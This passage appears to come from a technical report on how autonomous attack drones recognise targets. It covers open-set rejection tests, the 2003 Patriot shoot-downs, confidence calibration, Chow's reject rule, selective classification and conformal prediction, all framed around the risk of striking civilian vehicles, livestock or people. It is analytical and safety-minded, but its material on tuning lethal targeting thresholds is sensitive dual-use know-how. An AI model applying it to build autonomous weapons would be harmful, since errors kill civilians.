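Safaei and colleagues also measured how often the system gave the right answer when "unknown" counted as a sixth class. On visible-light images from all distances, the binary classifiers were right 86% of the time, compared with 82% for OpenMax and 81% for softmax. OpenMax was slightly ahead on visible-light images from 3 kilometres, at 81.8% against 81.2%. These figures combine three kinds of error (rejected targets, accepted unknowns and confusions between targets), so they do not show how often the system mistook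 an unknown vehicle for a target.

The method has the same gap as other one-versus-rest designs, because the T72 classifier learns to reject only the other four known vehicles.

The random division also mixes two problems. A drone's developers need to know what happens when the military vehicles are known and the pickup is not. But in some possible divisions, the pickup is a "target" and the T72 is the unknown vehicle to reject. An average over both kinds of division measures the general ability to notice new vehicles, but not the risk to civilian ones.

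### Livestock, farm machinery and wrecks

None of these radar, visible and thermal tests gives an error rate for livestock, farm machinery, wrecks or battlefield debris. The closest examples are the bulldozer in MSTAR and the two civilian vehicles in DSIAC, but the tests don't report separate rejection rates for them. Novak and colleagues' clutter test covered whatever bright objects were in 30 square kilometres of landscape but did not sort them by type.

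The radar clutter result would not transfer to a camera. A cow has no flat metal surfaces or corners, so it reflects radar very differently from a tank. A camera records outline and colour, and in a small patch of pixels a cow may resemble a vehicle more than it does on radar. The available evidence on animals still comes from ordinary photographs, such as the horses that a driving detector misclassified as pedestrians in He and colleagues' work.

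The software recognised the T72 without skirts in 247 of 251 images, which is weak evidence of how it would treat wrecks. A burnt-out tank has lost much more than its skirts, but a recogniser must tolerate missing parts to find damaged or partly hidden targets, so it will probably also accept some wrecks as targets.

Most of the confusers in these tests are other armies' vehicles, but tractors, cows and wrecks are common where small drones fly. A commander might not regret an attack on an unlisted enemy troop carrier, but mistaking a tractor for a target could kill a farmer, and these tests don't measure how often that mistake occurs.

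### The Patriot shoot-down of 2003

On 22 March 2003, two days into the US-led invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the Patriot's computer misidentified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The Patriot crew accepted the computer's recommendation and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

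A Royal Air Force inquiry identified the way Patriot classified targets as one of the causes of the shootdown. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile. Strictly, this was not an open-set error, because Patriot is designed to engage both aircraft and missiles and the Tornado therefore belonged to a category it handled. Patriot also relies on radar tracks instead of pictures. The case is still relevant because the wrong label determined how the crew treated the object.

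Other causes explain why nobody corrected the label. The inquiry cited the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio relay through another battery and had a poor picture of nearby air traffic. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly also failed, because either the jet did not send it or the battery could not receive it.

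Planners had prepared for heavy missile attacks, which call for fast automatic responses, but aircraft far outnumbered missiles. According to a US Defense Science Board review that Brookings cites, the first 30 days brought nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have had to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have made about four false detections alongside the nine real attacks.

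Human approval did not prevent a second shoot-down in the same war, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Patriot had misidentified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and an operator approved the recommendation to fire without checking the information independently.

The US Army later allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides when to fire. Crews still typically use automatic mode for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. But the computer assigns the class, so a jet that it labels as an anti-radiation missile falls under the rule for missiles. A drone with a rule against attacking civilian vehicles would have the same weakness if its detector reported a tractor as a tank.

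A small drone would also lack two of the safeguards that failed in 2003. Tractors and cows do not broadcast an identification signal, and a drone without a radio link cannot consult headquarters.

### How close the tests come to a small drone's view

These tests use three to ten target types, which is similar to what a small drone's detector might list, but they use unrealistically few unfamiliar types. Most of the tests with published rates held out between one and three, whereas a drone may fly over dozens of types of civilian vehicle and machine in a day.

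Testing so few confusers can make a system look either safe or dangerous. At 0.5 metres, the software of Novak and colleagues reported 75% of Humvee images as targets but only 5% of M35 images. Had they tested only the M35, the software would have seemed nearly safe. The hundreds of images of each confuser also showed a single vehicle from different angles. Another Humvee with a different load on its roof might have given a different result, just as fuel drums changed the result for the T72.

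Most of the held-out vehicles were near unfamiliar objects, which makes the tests more relevant to tractors and lorries than to cows.

The backgrounds were simpler than a battlefield. MSTAR's vehicles stood in the open, and the tests used small images cropped around each one. Safaei and colleagues also cropped each vehicle, using the box supplied in the data, and enlarged the crop to 224 by 224 pixels. A drone's detector has to find the object and draw the box itself. That box may cut off part of a vehicle or include a tree and a second vehicle, and either could change the features that the rejection check uses.

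Image sharpness is harder to compare. A camera image 640 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view covers about 1,150 metres of ground at a distance of 1 kilometre, or 1.8 metres per pixel. A 7-metre tank is four pixels long at that distance and 13 pixels long at 300 metres. A lens with a narrower field of view puts more pixels on the tank but covers less ground. Radar and camera pixels carry different information, so the Humvee error rates do not apply to a camera at the same resolution. However, both the radar and DSIAC results show that rejection gets worse as detail is lost.

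Unlike the radar aircraft, an attack drone flies towards its target, so its images get sharper. Brookings reports that Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 report on military AI for the Center for Naval Analyses, recommends using this advantage, since an unmanned system can be exposed to more risk and move closer before it decides. None of these recognition tests followed a single object from a distant view to a close one, so they do not show how many early errors a drone would correct as it approached.

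## What a confidence score means and when calibration fails

A drone that can decline to engage needs a confidence threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 means little unless its developers know how often detections with that score are right. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten detections scored 0.9 are correct. Developers can measure calibration and usually improve it, but the improvement may not carry over to new conditions or new kinds of object.

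### Calibration error

To measure calibration, developers run the detector on labelled pictures that were not in its training data. They sort the detections into bins by score, then compare each bin's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of detections n_b in each bin out of a total of N:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct_b − average score_b|

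The table works this out for 1,000 invented detections.

| Score bin | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| **ECE** | | | | | **0.115** |

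This detector is overconfident in every bin, by 11.5 percentage points on average.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. In the table, 705 of the 1,000 detections are correct. If the detector gave every detection a score of 0.705, its ECE would be zero, but no threshold could separate the correct detections from the wrong ones.

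Errors can also cancel within a bin. The top bin might contain 200 tanks seen from the side, all correctly identified, and 200 detections from overhead, of which 70% are correct. Together they are 85% correct, so lowering the bin's score to 0.85 would remove the gap, but the drone would still be wrong in 30% of the detections from overhead.

### Rescaling the scores

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in network design had made networks more accurate but worse calibrated. The simplest remedy it tested, and often the most effective, was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

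p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Developers choose the T that gives the highest probability to the correct classes of a held-out set of pictures. A T above 1 lowers the top score, and a T below 1 raises it.

With a T of 2, the tank's logits of 8, 5 and 4 become 4, 2.5 and 2. Its scores for tank, carrier and truck change from 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 to 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The top class stays the same because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest. The tank score for the harvester with logits of 5, 2 and 1 also drops from 0.94 to 0.74, so the detector still classifies it as a tank, with the same score as the real one.

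Two other methods adjust the final score. Platt scaling converts the score back to a logit, then multiplies it by one fitted number and adds another. Isotonic regression replaces each score with the frequency observed for similar scores, but never gives a higher raw score a lower result. In the table, it would change 0.95 to about 0.85. If a tractor reported as a tank has a higher raw score than a real tank, neither method can rank the tractor lower.

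Rescaling changes which detections pass a fixed threshold. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) applied temperature scaling to a detector of drones that was already well calibrated. The fitted temperature was 0.626, which slightly worsened the expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.051 to 0.058. At that temperature, a sigmoid score of 0.35 becomes 0.27 and no longer passes a threshold of 0.3. Developers therefore need to choose the threshold again whenever they recalibrate.

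### Why detectors need their own measure

A classifier gives one answer per picture, which can be right or wrong, but a detector can also draw a poor box or miss an object. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, compared ways of accounting for these errors. The most common measure, D-ECE, calculates ECE using precision, the share of detections that are correct. Another, LaECE, multiplies each bin's precision by the average overlap between the correct boxes in that bin and the real objects.

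The two measures require different scores. If a bin has a precision of 0.9 and an average overlap of 0.8, the ideal score is 0.9 under D-ECE and 0.72 under LaECE. Kuzucu and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO photographs from 12.8 to 1.3 percentage points, but its LaECE rose from 13.2 to 15.7. D-ECE is closer to what a drone needs when deciding whether to attack, since a slightly misplaced box around a truck still guides the drone to the truck.

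Even D-ECE usually depends on overlap, because a detection typically counts as correct only if its box overlaps the object by at least 50%. This rule works badly for small targets. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) studied infrared pictures of people taken from drones at heights of 60 to 130 metres. If a box 4 pixels wide and 12 high sits 2 pixels too far to one side and 1 pixel too low, the overlap is only 30% and the detection counts as wrong. The same shift on a box of 32 by 96 pixels leaves an overlap of 87%.

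Zhang and Su found that a detector trained to match its scores to the overlap between predicted and true boxes was worse calibrated than one with no calibration training. A measure based on the pixel distance between the boxes gave better results. A tank seen from a kilometre away may also be only a few pixels long, so a developer who measures calibration by overlap could conclude that good detections deserve low scores.

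Missed objects have no score to calibrate. After calibration with isotonic regression, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested, had a precision of 90% but found only 77% of the objects. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors also give no probability that a region is empty. If a drone's detector reports a truck but no person beside it, the truck's score does not measure the chance that someone is standing there.

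The confidence threshold also affects D-ECE, because it determines which detections enter the calculation. Many studies compute D-ECE from detections that score at least 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors, and the one with the worst D-ECE at that threshold had the best D-ECE at 0.7. A drone's developers should therefore measure calibration at the threshold the drone will use.

### Known targets in new conditions

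In December 2021, the news site Defense One reported on a US Air Force test in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed it at an angle. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which was almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data.

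If the 90% was an average score, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points. Both figures are an official's round numbers. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change hurt performance most. The program's targets were still missiles, but the view of them had changed, so this was not an open-set error.

Recalibration would have helped only partly. With labelled pictures from the second sensor, engineers could have lowered the scores from 0.9 to 0.25. Users would then have had reason not to rely on the program, but the program would still have been wrong three times in four.

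Ovadia and colleagues had already measured this problem on small photographs of everyday objects, which they altered in 16 ways, such as adding blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling reduced the median ECE across these alterations from 0.127 to 0.049, but for a quarter of them the ECE was still at least 0.18. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median of 0.037 and an upper quartile of 0.11. Five networks gave most of the benefit but still need five times the computing of one, which is a lot for a small drone.

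Recent findings on detectors are mixed. The table combines results from Kuzucu and colleagues with those from *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), which tested self-driving-car detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around objects. The calibrated versions use isotonic regression fitted in ordinary conditions. All figures are calibration errors in percentage points, but the two studies used different measures, so figures can only be compared within a row.

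| Detector | New conditions | Uncalibrated: ordinary | Uncalibrated: new | Calibrated: ordinary | Calibrated: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR, everyday photographs | Artificial corruptions | 12.7 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 10.7 |
| Deformable DETR, everyday photographs | Different photo collection | 12.7 | 16.4 | 7.7 | 17.2 |
| Deformable DETR, street scenes | Fog | 20.3 | 18.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
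| 3D detector with cameras | Artificial corruptions | 8.6 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 3D detector with laser scanner | Artificial corruptions | 15.5 | 22.5 | 1.9 | 7.1 |

Calibration nearly always helped, even in new conditions, but the error in those conditions was often at least twice its usual level. On a different photo collection, the calibrated detector did slightly worse than the uncalibrated one.

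Fog barely affected the calibrated detector's scores, but a combined error measure covering false reports, missed objects and poor boxes still rose from 57 to 70 out of 100. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that recalibration can repair confidence while accuracy still falls. The same caution applies to the most encouraging finding for drones, from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). The ECE of its YOLO detectors stayed at or below 0.03 in all weather, while two-stage and transformer detectors drifted more. But a detector can remain well calibrated on the vehicles it finds while finding fewer of them in the dark, and the detection performance of YOLOv8n, the smallest version of YOLOv8, dropped noticeably at night.

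Beemelmanns and colleagues tried to correct confidence scores during use by measuring how closely each object's features resembled those of correct detections in training. Under artificial corruptions, this lowered the camera detector's error only from 7.4 to 7.2. The method helped more when they calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary pictures, improved calibration in the new conditions but often worsened it in the original ones. Classifiers built on large pretrained networks were better calibrated in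 both conditions, but many of these networks are too large for a small drone.

A target grows in the picture as a drone approaches it. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, found that the scores of text-prompted detectors depend strongly on object size. YOLO-World's average score was 0.145 for small objects and 0.615 for large ones. Grounding DINO found half the small objects at a threshold of 0.13 and half the large ones at 0.48. A tractor mistaken for a tank would probably also score higher as the drone came closer, so a rising score is weak evidence that the target is real.

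The background can also change a score. Zhang and Su started with infrared pictures in which people barely stood out from their surroundings. They cut the people out and pasted them into pictures where people usually stood out clearly. The detector's confidence was on average 0.15 higher than when the people were pasted into pictures like the originals. The reverse swap lowered confidence by 0.11.

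Military data may include few labelled pictures to calibrate with. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that isotonic regression barely improved the raw scores or made them worse on the 3,671 radar images of the MSTAR collection. Recalibrating for a new area also normally requires labelled pictures from that area, and a one-way attack drone without a radio link sends none back.

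### Unfamiliar objects

Calibration can fail even in good light and from a familiar angle if the drone encounters objects that were not in the calibration pictures. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections in its test pictures a score of 0.9, and 900 of them are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. The drone then flies over farmland, where the detector makes another 1,000 detections with a score of 0.9, and 900 are again correct. But it also reports 500 tractors and harvesters as tanks with the same score. Now only 900 of 1,500 detections are correct, or 60%.

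Testing calibration on known classes could not have revealed this, because the test pictures and the calibration error would have been the same however many tractors the drone was going to meet. With 100 tractors instead of 500, 82% of the detections would be correct, and with 2,000, only 30% would be.

The general relationship is

share correct = share of reports that come from familiar conditions × share of those that are correct

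In the example, this is 1,000/1,500 × 0.9 = 0.6. Calibration on known classes estimates only the 0.9. The 1,000/1,500 depends on how many unfamiliar objects the drone passes and how many of them the detector reports as targets.

The example is not extreme. It has one open-set error for every two other reports, and Hosoya and colleagues found about the same ratio for their group of vehicles that included tanks. However, they used a different threshold, and their mix of objects may not resemble the mix found on farmland.

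Studies outside the military have found that classifiers can give unfamiliar objects high scores even when they identify known ones accurately. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three collections of plankton pictures. The classifiers identified known types with 96% to 98% accuracy, but gave 28% to 50% of the unknown images a score above 0.9. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise 10 types of bacteria from their DNA, then included sequences from 60 other types in the test. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a score of at least 0.9 were correct.

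Developers can include tractors in the calibration pictures and count each one reported as a tank as an error. If the mix matches the example, the calibrated score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. That score is accurate over similar farmland, but too low over a military road without tractors and too high where tractors outnumber tanks. It also doesn't help the drone tell tanks from tractors, because all 1,500 detections still have the same score.

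Calibration error averaged over all classes can hide large errors in individual classes. In the plankton study, each unknown type was mostly mistaken for one or a few known types. If a drone's detector reports most harvesters as tanks and hardly any as trucks, its tank scores may become badly misleading while its truck scores remain accurate.

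## Rules for deciding when to decline

Even if a drone's recognition score is perfectly calibrated, one in ten attacks made at a score of 0.9 will hit something other than a target. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the benefit of a correct attack and the harm of a wrong one.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct attack is worth B, a wrong one costs C, and declining costs nothing. If the object is a real target with probability p, the average result of attacking is

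pB − (1 − p)C

The drone should attack only if this is above zero, which means

p > C / (B + C)

This is a form of the rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If a wrong attack does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 0.5. If it does 9 times as much harm, the threshold is 0.9, and if it does 99 times as much, the threshold is 0.99.

Calibration errors do the most damage when C is large. Suppose C is 99B and the drone attacks objects scored 0.99, but only 90% of them are targets. The average result is 0.9B − 0.1 × 99B = −9B, so each attack loses, on average, as much as nine correct attacks gain. If C were equal to B, the same overconfidence would still leave an average gain of 0.8B.

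The estimated probability has to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the true probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

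If declining costs D, the drone should attack whenever the average result is better than −D, and the threshold falls to

(C − D) / (B + C)

With C at 99B, a D of 10B lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.89, and a D of 50B lowers it to 0.49. This formula suits a loss that occurs whatever the object is, such as the loss of the drone. If declining causes a loss, M, only when a real target escapes, the threshold is C / (B + C + M). An M of 50B then gives 0.66 instead of 0.49, because declining to attack a tractor no longer counts as a loss.

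In all these formulas, p is the probability that the object is a target of any kind. The infantry fighting vehicle that scored 0.62 for tank and 0.38 for carrier is almost certainly a target, although neither score is high. Adding the scores of all target classes does not give p if the detector uses a softmax over only target classes, because the sum is then always 1 and the drone would attack everything.

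### Risk and coverage

A developer who can't put numbers on B and C can choose a maximum error rate instead. This approach is called selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system with two numbers:

- Coverage = cases in which the system gives an answer / all cases.
- Risk = wrong answers / answers given.

The 1,000 invented detections used earlier to illustrate calibration error give the following results.

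| Score threshold | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 29.5% |
| 0.6 | 90% | 27.2% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 15.0% |

The risk-coverage curve plots these pairs. Here the detector withholds 60% of its answers but only halves its risk, because many of its mistakes have high scores.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's method chooses the threshold using labelled examples that the network did not train on. It ranks the examples by score and tries a series of thresholds. For each one, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few. It then looks for the threshold with the most coverage that keeps this upper limit below the target. The probability that the true error rate exceeds the limit is less than δ, which the developer sets in advance.

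The network misclassified 6.5% of small photographs in ten classes when it had to classify every one. With a target error rate of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, it classified 79% of new pictures and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it classified 96%.

The method needs enough data to prove that the risk is low, and Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much in *Available Guardrails*. Suppose the target is 90% correct answers, with a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system that misses it. A system whose true error rate is 5% needs 179 accepted examples for an 80% chance of passing, allowing up to 11 errors. If the developer wants separate guarantees for 50 groups, each group needs 450 examples. If the true error rate is 9%, just inside the 10% limit, each group needs 13,407. A guarantee for every combination of region, season and vehicle type could therefore require more labelled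 pictures than any drone developer has.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases come from the same distribution. Priye and colleagues tested this assumption on software that sorts users' requests by purpose. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, the share of correct answers fell to 75%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix raised that share to 94%, but coverage fell to 46%. A drone's developers could make this correction only if they knew how common tractors were along the route.

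Reweighting doesn't help when the correct answer for similar inputs changes, as when the same distant patch of pixels is usually an army truck on one road and a civilian truck on another. In a mild example, Priye and colleagues had to collect new labels and give up about half the coverage to get back above 90%. In a stronger example, the recalibrated system declined every case.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found a similar weakness in tests that included cancer images from a different hospital. Declining low-scoring cases became less effective at removing errors as conditions moved further from those in training. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not fix this, because it barely changes which cases rank highest.

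*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee low risk under every possible change unless it makes assumptions about the change or is allowed to abstain. A drone that abstains could keep this guarantee over unfamiliar countryside while classifying almost no objects.

### Declining for two reasons

A drone may need to decline because it can't tell which listed class an object belongs to, or because the object belongs to none of them. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for handling both.

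Let P_in(x) measure how common an image x is among listed objects, and P_out(x) how common it is among unfamiliar ones. Let m be the cost of giving a listed object the wrong class, u the cost of accepting an unfamiliar object and d the cost of declining a listed one. If p is the probability of the most likely listed class, accepting the image costs m(1 − p)P_in(x) + uP_out(x) on average, and declining costs dP_in(x). Dividing both by P_in(x) shows that the system should decline when

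m(1 − p) + u × P_out(x) / P_in(x) > d

The constants must also reflect how common unfamiliar objects are overall. The table applies the rule with m = 0.6, u = 0.3 and d = 0.1.

| Object | p | P_out / P_in | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tank | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.033 | Accept |
| Blurred vehicle, tank or carrier | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.255 | Decline |
| Harvester | 0.95 | 2 | 0.630 | Decline |

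Chow's rule is the special case in which u is zero. It gives the same decision for the clear tank and the harvester because their values of p are equal. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that when a new class appears, a threshold on the top softmax score can give arbitrarily bad decisions.

A score that is good at recognising unfamiliar objects may be worse at finding ordinary mistakes. Xia and Bouganis (2022) explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that training pushes softmax scores towards the probability that each listed class is correct, so a low top score is a good sign of a likely mistake. The energy score and similar measures lose part of that information. In a test with 200 known classes, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures better than softmax did, but this was because it scored misclassified familiar pictures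 more like correctly classified ones. Energy was no better than softmax at separating unfamiliar pictures from correctly classified ones.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) objects that researchers usually test unfamiliarity scores on whether they detect outliers, even when the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes. For a drone, mistaking a tank for a carrier may not matter, since both are targets. But if the class list also includes buses, a score that fails to flag ordinary mistakes could let the drone engage a bus that the detector has labelled an army truck.

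Xia and Bouganis's remedy, SIRC, combines a softmax score S₁ with a second measure S₂, such as the overall strength of the features:

S = −(1 − S₁) × (1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a)))

SIRC adjusts an object's softmax score using a second measure, S₂, which is the strength of the object's features. Its parameter a is set at three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar pictures, and b at 1 divided by the standard deviation. An object with a softmax score of 0.94 and average features gets −0.06, so S₂ barely changes its rank. If its features are six standard deviations weaker than average, it gets −1.27, which is lower than any object with average features can score. SIRC matched or beat plain softmax in its developers' tests, but it doesn't help a drone reject a harvester whose features are as strong as a tank's.

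Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, kept the two scores separate and required each picture to pass a threshold on both. They measured the area under the risk-coverage curve, counting every accepted unfamiliar object as an error. In a network trained on ImageNet, adding a Mahalanobis threshold to the softmax threshold reduced this area by 21% for unfamiliar objects very unlike the training classes, but by only 6% for those that resembled them. A second threshold would therefore help a drone more with cows than with tractors, which look more like its targets.

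Even those gains are optimistic, because they are calculated with the best pair of thresholds, chosen after the test results are known. In a stricter test, Li and colleagues chose thresholds using photographs of everyday objects as the unfamiliar pictures, then tested those thresholds on handwritten digits. Two thresholds still beat one, scoring an F1 of 26.0 out of 100 against 24.9 for the better single threshold. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have reached 31.9.

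The optimal rule is hard to apply because P_out can't be estimated from pictures of listed objects alone. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, proved that no method can learn the best rule from such pictures if the unfamiliar objects can be anything. They suggest adding unlabelled pictures from real use, which contain both listed and unfamiliar objects. A drone's developers could record video over the area and estimate the ratio by training a network to tell that footage from their target pictures. The estimate would apply only to that area. When tests by Narasimhan and colleagues contained kinds of unfamiliar object that weren't in the training mixture, a method trained on that mixture often did worse than methods that used only listed objects.

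### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of classes instead of a single class, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. PLUM, the unfamiliarity score that compares boxes of similar size, uses the same kind of ranking as conformal prediction.

Suppose a developer wants the correct class to be in the set at least 80% of the time and has nine labelled vehicles for calibration. For each vehicle, the software calculates 1 minus the score of the correct class, which measures how badly that class fits. The nine results, from lowest to highest, are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80.

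For a new object, the software tries each class y in turn. It calculates 1 minus the score of that class and compares the result with the n calibration values:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration values at least as large) / (n + 1)

The set contains every class whose p(y) is above 0.2. The table lists the scores and p(y) values for tank, carrier and truck.

| New object | Scores | p(y) | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
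| Clear tank | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | Tank |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | Tank, carrier |
| Distant vehicle | 0.36, 0.33, 0.31 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | Empty |
| Harvester | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | Tank |

A drone could attack only when the set contains at least one class and every class in it is a target. It would then decline to attack the distant vehicle but would attack the harvester.

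The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration objects and the new object is equally likely. If so, the new object's value for its correct class is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The correct class is left out of the set only if its value is one of the two largest, which happens at most two times in ten. This argument works for any detector, though a poor one needs larger sets to meet the target.

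The guarantee is an average over all objects, so it does not establish how often a set containing only "tank" is right. Suppose a detector has labels for both army and civilian trucks, with a 90% guarantee. The drone passes 50 army trucks and 950 civilian ones, so about 100 sets can be wrong. All 100 could be civilian trucks that the software labels as army trucks. If it also labels all 50 army trucks correctly, the guarantee still holds, but two in three of the resulting attacks hit civilian trucks.

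An unfamiliar class breaks the assumption of exchangeability, which is that the calibration pictures and the new picture could equally well have come in any order. If the calibration pictures show only tanks, carriers and trucks, a picture of a harvester could not have been among them. The prediction set also cannot contain the correct class, because "harvester" is not one of the available classes.

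Missing classes cause errors even when objects are exchangeable. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the share of prediction sets containing the correct class can't exceed the share of objects whose class has already appeared in the data. In one of their examples, half of the new objects belong to new classes, so prediction sets meant to contain the correct class 90% of the time contain it at most 50% of the time.

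### Extensions to new classes and detectors

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the set, which stands for any class not yet seen. To decide when to leave it out, they build on an old method for estimating the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a species not yet seen. The more types appear only once in the data, the higher that chance is. In its simplest form, the test calculates

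(1 + number of types seen exactly once) / (n + 1)

Suppose a developer has labelled 199 objects, and nine types appear only once. Adding one to each count gives 10/200, or 0.05. The software can leave out the joker, the label that stands for any new type, if this figure is no higher than the share of errors the developer has set aside for new types. A more precise version also checks whether the new object's features resemble those of the rare types.

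In exchange, Xie and colleagues assume that new classes come from the same population as the labelled data. That would be reasonable if someone labelled a random sample of everything along the drone's route, including each kind of farm machine. The assumption fails badly with a normal target dataset. If the dataset has 199 pictures of tanks, carriers and trucks, and no type appears only once, the result is 1/200. The software would then treat new types as very rare and usually leave out the joker, even on a flight over farmland.

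Detectors raise a different problem, because they also decide how many objects there are. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates the score threshold, a margin around each box and the size of each object's set of possible classes. On COCO photographs, this limited the average error in location and class to about 10%, and the sets contained only 1.04 classes on average.

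The guarantee covers only the objects that people have labelled. An error occurs when the detector misses a labelled object, when the enlarged box doesn't cover it, or when the set leaves out its class. False reports don't count as errors, so a picture with no labelled objects always has none. If the harvester is alone in a field and nobody has labelled it, the detector can report it as a tank without affecting the guarantee.

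For an attack drone, this guarantee can even encourage the wrong behaviour, because the method lowers the score threshold to avoid missing objects. In the best setting, it kept about 19 boxes per photograph, although each photograph contains only about seven labelled objects. Keeping extra boxes is sensible for a train that must not miss an obstacle, but a drone that attacks what it reports needs a limit on false reports. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) also builds a set of classes for each object and widens the box to allow for all of them, but the sets still contain only listed classes.

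A selective guarantee, like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, limits the share of accepted reports that are wrong, which is closer to what a drone needs. But the guarantee covers tractors only if the calibration data include them in realistic numbers.

### Who sets the costs

None of these methods can calculate how bad a wrong attack is. Narasimhan and colleagues leave the user to set the penalties. Geifman and El-Yaniv avoid using penalties because they are often hard to set, and give the example of an autopilot that must decide when to hand control back to the driver. But choosing a maximum error rate requires the same judgement, because it sets how many wrong attacks are acceptable for each correct one.

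Chow's rule also works in reverse. A drone that attacks above a threshold t treats the cost of a wrong attack as

C = B × t / (1 − t)

Choosing a threshold of 0.9 means counting a wrong attack as 9 times as bad as a correct one is good, and choosing 0.999 means counting it as 999 times as bad. Someone who believes that no military gain could justify killing a farmer would need a threshold of 1, and a drone with that threshold would never attack.

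A single value of C is also too simple, because a wrong attack on an abandoned trailer does less harm than one on a full bus. Suppose an object has a 97% chance of being a target, a 2% chance of being a tractor and a 1% chance of being a bus. If the harm is 20B for hitting the tractor and 200B for hitting the bus, the average result of attacking is 0.97B − 0.4B − 2B = −1.43B, so the drone should decline. If the remaining 3% were instead the chance of an abandoned trailer, with a harm of B, the drone should attack. A detector that outputs only target classes can't distinguish these cases.

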